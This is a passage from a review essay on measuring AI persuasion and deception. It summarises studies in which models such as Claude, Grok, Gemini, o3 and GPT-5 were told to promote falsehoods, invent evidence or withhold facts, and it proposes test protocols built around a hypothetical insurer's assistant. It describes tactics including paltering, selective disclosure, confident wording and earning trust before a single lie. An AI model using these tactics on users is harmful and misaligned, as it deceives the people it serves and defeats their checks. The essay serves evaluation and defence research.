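| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be truthful | 818 | 4.55 points | 10.98 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could lie, Studies 1 and 2 found no clear truth advantage, since the differences between the two directions were small enough to be due to chance. The margins of error allow for a truth advantage of up to about 1 point in Study 1 and 3.6 points in Study 2. The standard model's safeguards did not help either. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards.

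These averages don't show that large shifts were more common among participants who heard the case against their theory. In Study 1, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants who heard the case for a theory more often shifted slightly, from doubting it to thinking it might have some merit. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in Study 4. Participants who heard the case for one theory also became more inclined to believe other theories that the chat had not covered, so an evaluator who asks about a single claim may underestimate the harm.

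All of these people started out unsure, so the results do not show how far the same model would move a convinced sceptic, or whether it could make a believer more certain.

### What a truthful persuader can still do

Instructing the model to be truthful cut the rise in belief by roughly 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.55, while the model remained about as good at arguing against theories. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so, and often argued against the theory once it had begun to state accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.55, the other conversations must have raised belief by nearly 8 points, which is still less than the 11.9-point rise without the instruction.

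A persuader that obeyed but stayed truthful was therefore still about two-thirds as effective at misleading people. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the model changing sides, but on these averages, slightly more than half of it came from the model being less persuasive when it did obey.

Paltering probably explains much of what remained. Even when the model had permission to lie, most of its claims were accurate. In the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. Some theories may have more true facts that seem to support them, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy, but it does show that the model could raise belief substantially without many false statements.

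The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 has weaknesses too. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the Study 3 participants were about 11 years younger on average. The researchers also did not preregister Study 3. Randomly assigning participants to the truthful model or the unrestricted one would show how much of the reduction came from the instruction.

A truthfulness instruction may protect users less when the evidence is private. The model knows a great deal about famous conspiracy theories, and most of the accurate facts count against them, but the insurer's assistant could mislead users with selected truths without reaching a fact that forced it to argue the opposite side.

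### Three frontier models that complied and one that mostly did not

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four of the most advanced models at the time. The models all had their developers' normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Average change in belief |
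|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so people who talked with it ended up believing the theory less. The other three models moved people by about 20 points on average in either direction, although Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them.

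Claude raised belief the most of the four models, even though its share of false claims was about half of Gemini's. An evaluator therefore cannot judge how dangerous a model is by counting its false statements. This comparison does not show that lying is useless, however, because the models differed in many other ways.

Beliefs changed more than in the GPT-4o studies, but the newer models may not be the only reason. The median conversation lasted almost ten minutes, compared with five or six in those studies, and the models wrote about twice as much as standard GPT-4o had.

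GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a capable model can decline to promote well-known falsehoods. The same model might still follow an instruction to present a customer's private claims file selectively, because each sentence would be true and the instruction might look like ordinary customer service.

### What people would say in public

Costello and colleagues also asked Study 4 participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored each post's stance. Nobody published the posts, but the researchers counted a post as shared if its author's rating was above 50.

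After people heard the case against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Hearing the case for a theory generally had much less effect. The share who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance. It did not clearly change with Gemini, but with GPT-5.2 it fell by 20.8 points.

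Differences in belief cannot explain this gap, because the debunking conversations reduced people's willingness to share even when they did not reduce belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing claims that could damage their reputation. This caution would limit the spread of falsehoods, but a person who keeps a new false belief private also gives others fewer chances to correct it.

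### A quiz with paid human persuaders

People who change their answer on a rating scale might not act differently when a mistake costs them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a ten-question quiz that paid participants for right answers. Each question had two options and concerned trivia, illusions or forecasts.

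Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with another participant and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the chat partner was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned a bonus when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, but they did not know the partner's aim.

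| Persuader | Right answers when steered towards the truth | Right answers when steered towards the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude swayed quiz takers more than paid humans did, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose that answer 45.7% of the time. People who worked alone were wrong on about 30% of questions, so Claude's arguments raised the error rate by 15.1 percentage points.

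Claude seems to have had a stronger effect when lying, since its lies lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and its truthful advice raised it by only 12.2. But people alone were already right on 70.2% of questions, so Claude had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Truthful advice eliminated about 41% of the errors people made alone (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while deceptive advice eliminated about 22% of their right answers (15.1 ÷ 70.2). Whether Claude had a truth advantage therefore depends on whether the evaluator measures the change in points or as a share of the answers that could change. Costello and colleagues largely avoided this problem by recruiting people who started near the middle of the scale.

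In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories and used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with truthful persuasion and 57.8% with deceptive persuasion. DeepSeek misled people more successfully than the human persuaders in the first experiment, but its truthful advice was not significantly more persuasive than theirs. This comparison is less reliable than the one for Claude because the second experiment had no human persuaders of its own.

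Part of the AI persuaders' success may come from how they write. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for humans. It also used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used these words often. This fits Kidd and Birhane's argument that people learn readily from sources that sound certain. But Liu and colleagues did not vary the wording experimentally, so some other feature of Claude's messages could be responsible. Claude's lead over humans narrowed over the ten questions, mainly where it argued for wrong answers.

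### More claims, fewer of them accurate

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger study of what makes AI persuasive. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. They measured agreement with each position from 0 to 100 and compared people who had talked with a persuasive model with a control group, so any general drift in opinion cancelled out. Most of the issues were matters of opinion, so the study doesn't measure a truth advantage, but it does show what makes a model persuasive and what happens to its accuracy as it becomes more persuasive.

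The researchers tried eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

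The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100, but accuracy fell under the conditions that made the strongest models most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the user most, and sent only that reply. For open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked these models or GPT-4o for falsehoods.

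Whether the falsehoods themselves persuaded people is less clear. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. The test was weak, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A stronger result is that conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

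Even so, someone who questions an AI system built to persuade may come away with many false claims. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted some participants a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. This is one of the few measurements of how long AI persuasion lasts, although it concerns political attitudes rather than belief in a planted falsehood.

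Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons behind it, and trained others on details such as age and party. Of the four advantages an assistant may have over its user, knowing about the user mattered least in political argument. It may matter more when different users need to hear quite different facts.

### A game in which only the persuader has the facts

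In all these experiments, the evidence was public. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced MindGames, a game that gives the persuader privileged information. They designed it to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want.

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things the target may care about. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite proposal. To win, it has to reveal two of the four effects the target doesn't know and withhold the other two.

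A made-up example about the kitchen floor has the same structure. The customer is choosing between three contractors and cares equally about speed, quality and the length of the guarantee. On each of these, a contractor scores +1 if better than average, 0 if average and −1 if worse. She counts any score she doesn't know as 0. The assistant's goal is to get her to choose contractor A. Asterisks in the table mark the four scores available only to the assistant.

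| Contractor | Speed | Quality | Guarantee | Total from what she knows | Total after two chosen facts | Total with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B | +1* | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| C | +1 | −1* | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

At first she prefers C. The assistant tells her that A is fast and that C does poor work. Both statements are true, and she switches to A. If the assistant also told her that B is fast and offers a long guarantee, she would choose B.

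She now wrongly believes that A is the best choice, but she is better off than before she asked, because A is better than C. Selective disclosure can therefore improve someone's decision while leaving them with a false belief. An evaluator who only asked whether the advice had helped her would miss what she lost by not hearing about B.

### How o3 and human persuaders played

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran three versions of the game with humans and OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 as persuaders. The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half of the conditions, and had to ask or guess in the rest.

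In Experiment 1, the target was a program that chose the best proposal given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. It took every disclosure at face value and drew no inferences from what the persuader left out, so unravelling fails with this kind of listener.

Guessing rarely works against this target. To win, the persuader must pick both of the two winning facts and neither of the two losing facts. The other five of the nine facts make no difference. If the persuader picks *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of avoiding both losing facts is (7/9)ⁿ. If it avoids them, its chance of having picked both winning facts is 1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ. The product of the two is its chance of winning, which peaks at about 7.5%, with six picks.

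In Experiment 2, people replaced the program. The researchers told them which outcomes to value and paid them a bonus for making the best choice according to those values. In Experiment 3, people followed their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

| Target | Persuader | Success when the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted | Success when the persuader could see it |
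|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | Human | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 was excellent at choosing what to reveal when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find this out itself. In the harder condition, it disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders disclosed 2.5 and asked more questions. Many of o3's extra disclosures were therefore facts it should have withheld.

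This weakness may be easy to remove. Moore and colleagues had found it in an earlier model, o1-preview, which won about 20% of games when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. It won 60% after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80% when each turn offered it a choice between asking and disclosing, though they ran only 20 games for each variation. An insurer could easily include similar guidance in its assistant's instructions. It could also give the assistant the customer's earlier messages and purchases, which would bring it closer to the easier condition.

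With people as targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only when the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not match their supposed values. In Experiment 3, this left o3 with 23 games in one condition and 18 in the other, so its 94% success rate represents 17 wins out of 18. When the researchers included the excluded games, o3 still did significantly better than humans in that condition, but its improvement from seeing the target's values was no longer significant.

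### Why o3 won people over while telling them more

In Experiments 2 and 3, o3 disclosed about twice as many facts per game as human persuaders did, which would be surprising if it persuaded people mainly by withholding facts. Moore and colleagues also calculated how the program would have responded to the facts that came up in each conversation. In the harder condition of Experiment 2, o3 would have persuaded the program in 2% of games, but it persuaded people in 51%.

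Some of this difference comes from how the program treats ties. If the assistant tells the customer only that C does poor work, all three contractors have a total of 0. The program would stay with C, its original choice, but a person might accept the assistant's recommendation of A because A seems just as good. In Experiment 2, people made the same choice as the program in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. They chose better than the program in the remaining 19% and almost never chose worse, so being persuaded in this experiment was not usually a sign of poor reasoning.

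Many people also volunteered what o3 needed to know, so in the harder condition of Experiment 2 it asked about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used that information to pick the right facts would have convinced the program too.

The transcripts suggest that o3 also used two other methods. One was to change what the target cared about. In a game about school lunches, o3 told a person who valued choice that a longer menu leads to waste, queues and less healthy meals. The other was to invent details. The game specified only whether a proposal would raise, lower or not affect each outcome, but in conversations about ocean energy, o3 described slow-turning turbines that would shelter fish, a 2% royalty for local towns and a 12% rise in coastal incomes. The program responded only to the facts in the game, so such inventions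 could not sway it, but people had no way to check them. A handful of transcripts cannot show how often o3 did this or how much it helped.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may also have succeeded by flooding conversations with information, which would be consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Moore and colleagues' data give this little support. Games in which the persuader disclosed more facts were not significantly more successful, and in Experiment 2 longer messages were associated with less success. However, the samples were so small that a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

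MindGames therefore isolates selective disclosure only when the target is a program. When the target is a person, a persuader with privileged information can also recommend, reframe and invent. To measure withholding alone, researchers could let the model send only statements from a fixed list of true facts, much as Farina and colleagues let senders show only real balls from the urn. Because the game records only a choice, researchers could also ask people to rate their belief in each proposal before and after the conversation.

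### Varying what the user can look up

None of these experiments varied the user's access to evidence while keeping the persuader the same. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches for every quiz taker, so their results don't show how many of Claude's lies a search would have exposed. In MindGames, the target could never see the missing facts. Comparing results across the experiments does little to isolate the effect of access, because the experiments also differ in their models, subjects, incentives and measures.

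The missing experiment would be simple to design. All participants would discuss an insurance claim with the same assistant, which would have the claims file and an instruction to discourage a payout. One group would have only the chat, another could also search the web, and a third could open the file. Within each group, the researchers would randomly decide whether the assistant could lie or only select among true facts. They would record what participants believed before and after the chat, and whether the third group opened the file. If people in that group opened it and still believed that the policy would not pay, access to the evidence would not be enough to protect them. If few opened it, the experiment would measure their habits more than the value of the evidence.

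## Testing whether users notice that they are being misled

The customer with the ruined floor cannot open the claims file, but she can still consider whether to trust the assistant. She may ask the insurer for the assessor's report or talk to a broker if something seems wrong, but otherwise she has no reason to check. An evaluator therefore needs to find out how often users notice that an assistant is misleading them, and whether noticing changes what they do.

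### How a novice can judge an expert

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes the novice/expert problem. A novice has to decide whom to believe about a subject, but does not know enough about it to test the experts against her own opinions. The problem goes back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

Goldman compares the novice with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. He can therefore judge whether each witness had the opportunity and ability to know the truth, even though he doesn't know it himself. He also has to consider whether each witness is sincere.

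In the kitchen case, the assistant does well on opportunity and ability because it has read the claims file and can interpret a policy. This makes it more credible, even though the insurer may have told it to discourage claims. Privileged information can therefore make a misleading adviser more convincing.

The customer might look for several other signs of reliability.

| Sign | What the customer can check | Can the system produce it when its answer is wrong? |
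|---|---|---|
| A confident, detailed answer | She can see it in the chat | Yes |
| A logical argument | Whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, but not whether the reasons are complete | Yes |
| Good replies to follow-up questions | She can ask as many as she likes | Often |
| Citations | Public sources, but not the claims file | Yes, but she can expose a false public citation |
| Agreement from someone else | She can ask a broker, who has not seen the file either | Not if the other person is independent |
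| A record of accurate answers | Only if someone tells her which answers were right | It can be accurate until it has a reason to mislead her |

A fluent system can produce most of the easily checked signs of reliability whether or not its claims are true. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that experts have a large advantage from their training, so a user has little hope of working out the truth herself. She could use the system's record of accuracy, since anyone can count right and wrong answers, but someone would have to tell her which answers were right.

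### Five conversations with the same adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people use such a record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and students in a trial run got only 47% right.

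Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the adviser's record. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's answer in two of these conversations, so agreement did not indicate whether it was accurate. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

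The researchers gave ground-truth feedback to all 123 participants in Experiment 1 by showing them the right answer after each conversation. The 128 participants in Experiment 2 received no such feedback. In both experiments, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time.

In Experiment 3, a stricter test, the researchers randomly assigned 420 participants to receive feedback or not. The final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer instead of having conversations.

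| Experiment | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and right, with feedback | 67% | (not tested) | 21% |
| 3: sure and right, no feedback | 38% | (not tested) | 48% |
| 3: hints, with feedback | 25% | (not tested) | 6% |
| 3: hints, no feedback | 19% | (not tested) | 16% |

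*Share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the final question.*

People relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong if they received feedback, but without feedback the adviser's record made no clear difference. The gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 could be due to chance. Even so, it is striking that after four conversations with an adviser that was wrong every time, 48% of participants let it talk them out of a correct answer they had felt nearly certain of.

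Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure. In Experiment 1, 61% followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. An estimated 40% would have switched by chance, given their low confidence in their answers.

A good record can also make a later falsehood more convincing. In Experiment 1, when the adviser that had always been right argued for a wrong answer in the final conversation, it persuaded 96% of participants. An insurer's assistant could likewise answer a customer's routine questions honestly for months and mislead her only about an expensive claim.

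Trust in the AI advisers mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed their mistakes. Conversations were more persuasive than hints, but an adviser's track record had a similar effect on both. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have learned whether the adviser's answer was a useful clue, without developing any special trust through conversation.

The adviser in these experiments had a hidden goal and usually knew more than the participant, but it had no privileged information. Participants could have looked up most of the answers, but the researchers asked them not to. Participants also earned nothing for being right, so people with money at stake might be more careful.

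### Catching an error but still trusting the adviser

The participants in Experiment 3 who received no feedback resisted many of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had heard only wrong answers were no more sceptical in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

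People also had trouble telling a mistake from deception. After Experiment 1, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the always-wrong adviser, the ratings averaged 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, respectively. Participants had learned from the feedback that the adviser was wrong, but not why. The difference matters because a customer who suspects a careless mistake may just ask the same assistant again.

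### Human and AI advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers and included 386 people, 263 of whom received advice and feedback. The researchers gave the human advisers the same instructions as the model, and each adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

When GPT-5 disagreed with a participant in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. A perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than human advisers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers, these figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

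Human advisers may have benefited less because they often explained right answers badly. When told to argue for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser told a participant that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Such mistakes alert listeners to an adviser's ignorance, while a model that can explain almost anything fluently gives them fewer clues.

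People were also poor at arguing for answers they believed to be wrong. In final conversations where the human adviser had first given the same correct answer as the participant but then had to argue against it, the adviser succeeded only 26% of the time. This may be because people find lying difficult. If so, experience with human liars could prepare users poorly for noticing an AI system's falsehoods.

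### When true answers had an advantage

People could detect falsehoods without feedback if true arguments were generally more convincing than false ones. Jones and colleagues found this advantage only in some circumstances. In the final conversations of Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded 76% of participants when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, but the difference was not significant. In Experiment 4, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a smaller gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

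The researchers then combined 677 conversations, drawn from all four experiments, in which the AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its record could not distort the comparison. The truth advantage grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. The increase came almost entirely from people who were confident and right, because they were harder to mislead.

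Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so about 12% of initial answers were both confident and correct (0.21 × 0.55). People who ask a chatbot for help are probably even less likely to be sure of the right answer already.

Conversation seems to matter too, because a bare hint had no truth advantage in Experiment 3. Follow-up questions can expose a weak argument. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. When told to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, the model conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, AI advisers conceded in 8% of conversations when they had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 when they defended the truth.

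Concessions may be disappearing as a sign of a false answer. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most concessions, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a falsehood.

The experiments also cannot show that an argument has an advantage because its conclusion is true. A model may argue better for the answer it would give without instructions. If so, the advantage would disappear or reverse on questions where training had taught the model something false.

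### Faulty logic in a deceptive explanation

Some users might detect a deceptive explanation by noticing gaps in its reasoning. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. The 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a label of true or false, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Some of the feedback was honest and some was deceptive.

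Deceptive labels alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation strengthened these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, but that comparison was not preregistered, and honest explanations may have had less room to change the ratings of people who were already right.

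The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI had labeled the headline correctly. When the AI called a false headline true, invalid explanations helped people resist the claim, leaving their belief in the headline 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. When the AI called a true headline false, validity made no significant difference.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This could help against careless deception, but a valid argument can start from false premises. It would also do little against paltering (misleading people with true statements), which need not involve a logical error.

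### Detail and a confident tone

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 participants to judge factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI response. They varied two of the cues that a system can most easily produce, giving the responses either little or much detail (such as facts, statistics and citations) and a slightly, moderately or very confident tone.

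Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted people's beliefs, but were less likely to make them change sides. A user who distrusts only very confident responses may therefore fail to question the more persuasive ones. The experiment didn't test whether participants could identify deception, so it shows which features of a response influence people, but not how well those features help them find errors.

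Participants went against the AI's position surprisingly often, but Wu and colleagues found that many of them had misunderstood which side the AI was on. An evaluator who counted every decision against the AI as successful resistance would overestimate how well people detect bad advice.

### Who was easier to mislead

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied which people are most vulnerable to different kinds of deception. They analysed 3,360 messages from four model families and identified eight strategies: information manipulation, logical fallacies, changing the subject, exploiting uncertainty, emotional manipulation, appeals to social norms, slanted framing and misuse of authority.

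The researchers then assigned 602 people to ten groups of about 60. Eight groups read messages that each used one of the strategies, one group read messages that combined three, and a control group read purely factual messages. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the messages. Each participant rated their agreement with ten policy claims, on subjects such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars, before and after reading a message about each. Half of the messages opposed the participant's initial view.

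Only two strategies changed opposing views significantly more than the factual messages did. Information manipulation (inventing facts or showing only part of the data) moved people in the intended direction in 69.7% of cases. Exploiting uncertainty (keeping a claim vague and challenging others to disprove it) did so in 57.3%. Because information manipulation covers two tactics, the result does not show whether inventing facts or showing partial data had the larger effect.

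People who said they knew more about a topic were harder to sway with either strategy. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were better at resisting slanted framing and attempts to change the subject. Trust in AI did not predict how far people moved. Yeo and colleagues describe people with little interest in a topic as more vulnerable to emotional manipulation and slanted framing, but their coefficients for interest are positive, which would normally mean that greater interest made people easier to sway.

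Danry and colleagues found that the same traits gave people less protection. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no significant difference to the effect of deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a false headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe the headline after a deceptive explanation.

People were asked about their knowledge at different points in the two studies, which could explain part of this conflict. Yeo and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with a topic before showing them the message, whereas Danry and colleagues asked about knowledge after the AI gave its feedback. Reading a convincing explanation may make people feel well informed. But the studies also differed in many other ways, so this is only a possibility.

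In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert were no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoyed thinking hard about problems resisted slightly better, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a measure of this trait. Evaluators should therefore measure directly whether participants notice that they are being misled, instead of assuming that knowledgeable ones will.

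Users who notice a suspicious detail in a deceptive message may still find the message persuasive. Yeo and colleagues asked ten people to think aloud while reading deceptive messages. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but still found the overall argument plausible. Another doubted the figures in a message about banning the sale of petrol cars, yet moved from strong opposition to neutral. Ten participants are too few to show how common this is.

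### Training that makes errors harder to catch

Training can also remove signs that would help people spot a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people approve of, so an error that looks right can earn the same reward as a correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues reported that this training made wrong answers harder for evaluators to catch. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop showed a related effect of RLHF. Both results come from models that are now old.

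Jones and colleagues' transcripts allow a rough comparison of two later models on the same questions. GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When arguing for a falsehood, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, while the share with outright false statements was nearly the same. Users who had learned to be wary of flattery would have had less warning from GPT-5. The comparison does not show whether training on human approval caused any of these differences.

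Misleading statements are hard to identify even for people who study the transcripts. When two of the researchers coded the same conversations, their agreement on this category was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The advisers relied on misleading truths alone in only 1.4% of conversations, so these experiments mainly tested whether people notice lies, and misleading truths may be harder to notice.

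### A test protocol

To test whether customers in the kitchen case notice when they are being misled, an evaluator could randomly assign them to four versions of the assistant. One would give accurate answers, one would lie, one would mislead by selecting true facts, and one would make an honest mistake. Some customers in each group would later learn the truth about several earlier answers. The others would not, as in ordinary use.

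| When | What to ask or record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Whether the policy pays, how sure she is, and how much she knows about insurance | The chat itself could change how knowledgeable she feels |
| During the chat | Whether she challenges a claim, opens a source or asks for the file | This shows whether she checks without a prompt |
| Straight after the chat | Whether the policy pays, how sure she is, and which answer the assistant favoured | She may have misunderstood the assistant |
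| After the questions about belief | Whether anything was false, one-sided or missing, and what it was | Asking earlier could make her suspicious and change her answer about the policy |
| After she has described any problem | Whether she suspects a mistake or a deliberate attempt to mislead her | Her answer may affect whom she asks next |
| In a later chat | Whether she follows the same assistant's wrong advice on a new question | She may catch an error and still trust the assistant |
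| Some days later | Whether the policy pays, and what she has checked since | Doubts may grow, fade or lead her to the evidence |

The group given accurate answers shows how many people would be suspicious even if they were not misled. Suppose 40 out of 100 customers say the lying assistant misled them, but 35 out of 100 say the same about the accurate one. Lying has then raised suspicion by only 5 percentage points. If 30 of the 40 suspicious customers still believe that the policy will not pay, suspicion has mostly failed to correct the false belief. The evaluator should therefore report detection, belief and later reliance separately, and could use the same measures to see whether a verification tool helps.

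The evaluator should ask customers who heard only selected truths what else they would need to know, and let them request the assessor's report. Asking them to mark false sentences, as one would with customers who heard lies, would give the assistant a perfect score, because it said nothing false. A customer who requests the report has noticed that the relevant information is missing, even if she cannot say what the report contains.

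A single rating of trust or bias cannot replace these measures. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed it on the final question. In Experiment 3, participants who received no feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, but relied on it just as much. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants even rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories more positively than the one that argued against them.

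## Testing whether a correction reverses the false belief

A customer who never suspects the assistant may still hear the truth from someone else. Suppose the assistant told her that her floor was ruined by a slow leak, a cause her policy does not cover, and she decided not to claim. Three weeks later, the insurer tells her in a letter that there was no slow leak. Even if the letter changes her mind about the policy, she may go on reasoning as if the leak had happened.

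### Why a retracted claim can keep its influence

Psychologists have found that false information continues to shape people's beliefs and reasoning after they have read a correction, which is called the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one withdraws that explanation. The researchers then ask questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Participants typically still rely on the withdrawn explanation, even when they remember the correction. Warning people beforehand that misinformation tends to persist does not eliminate the effect.

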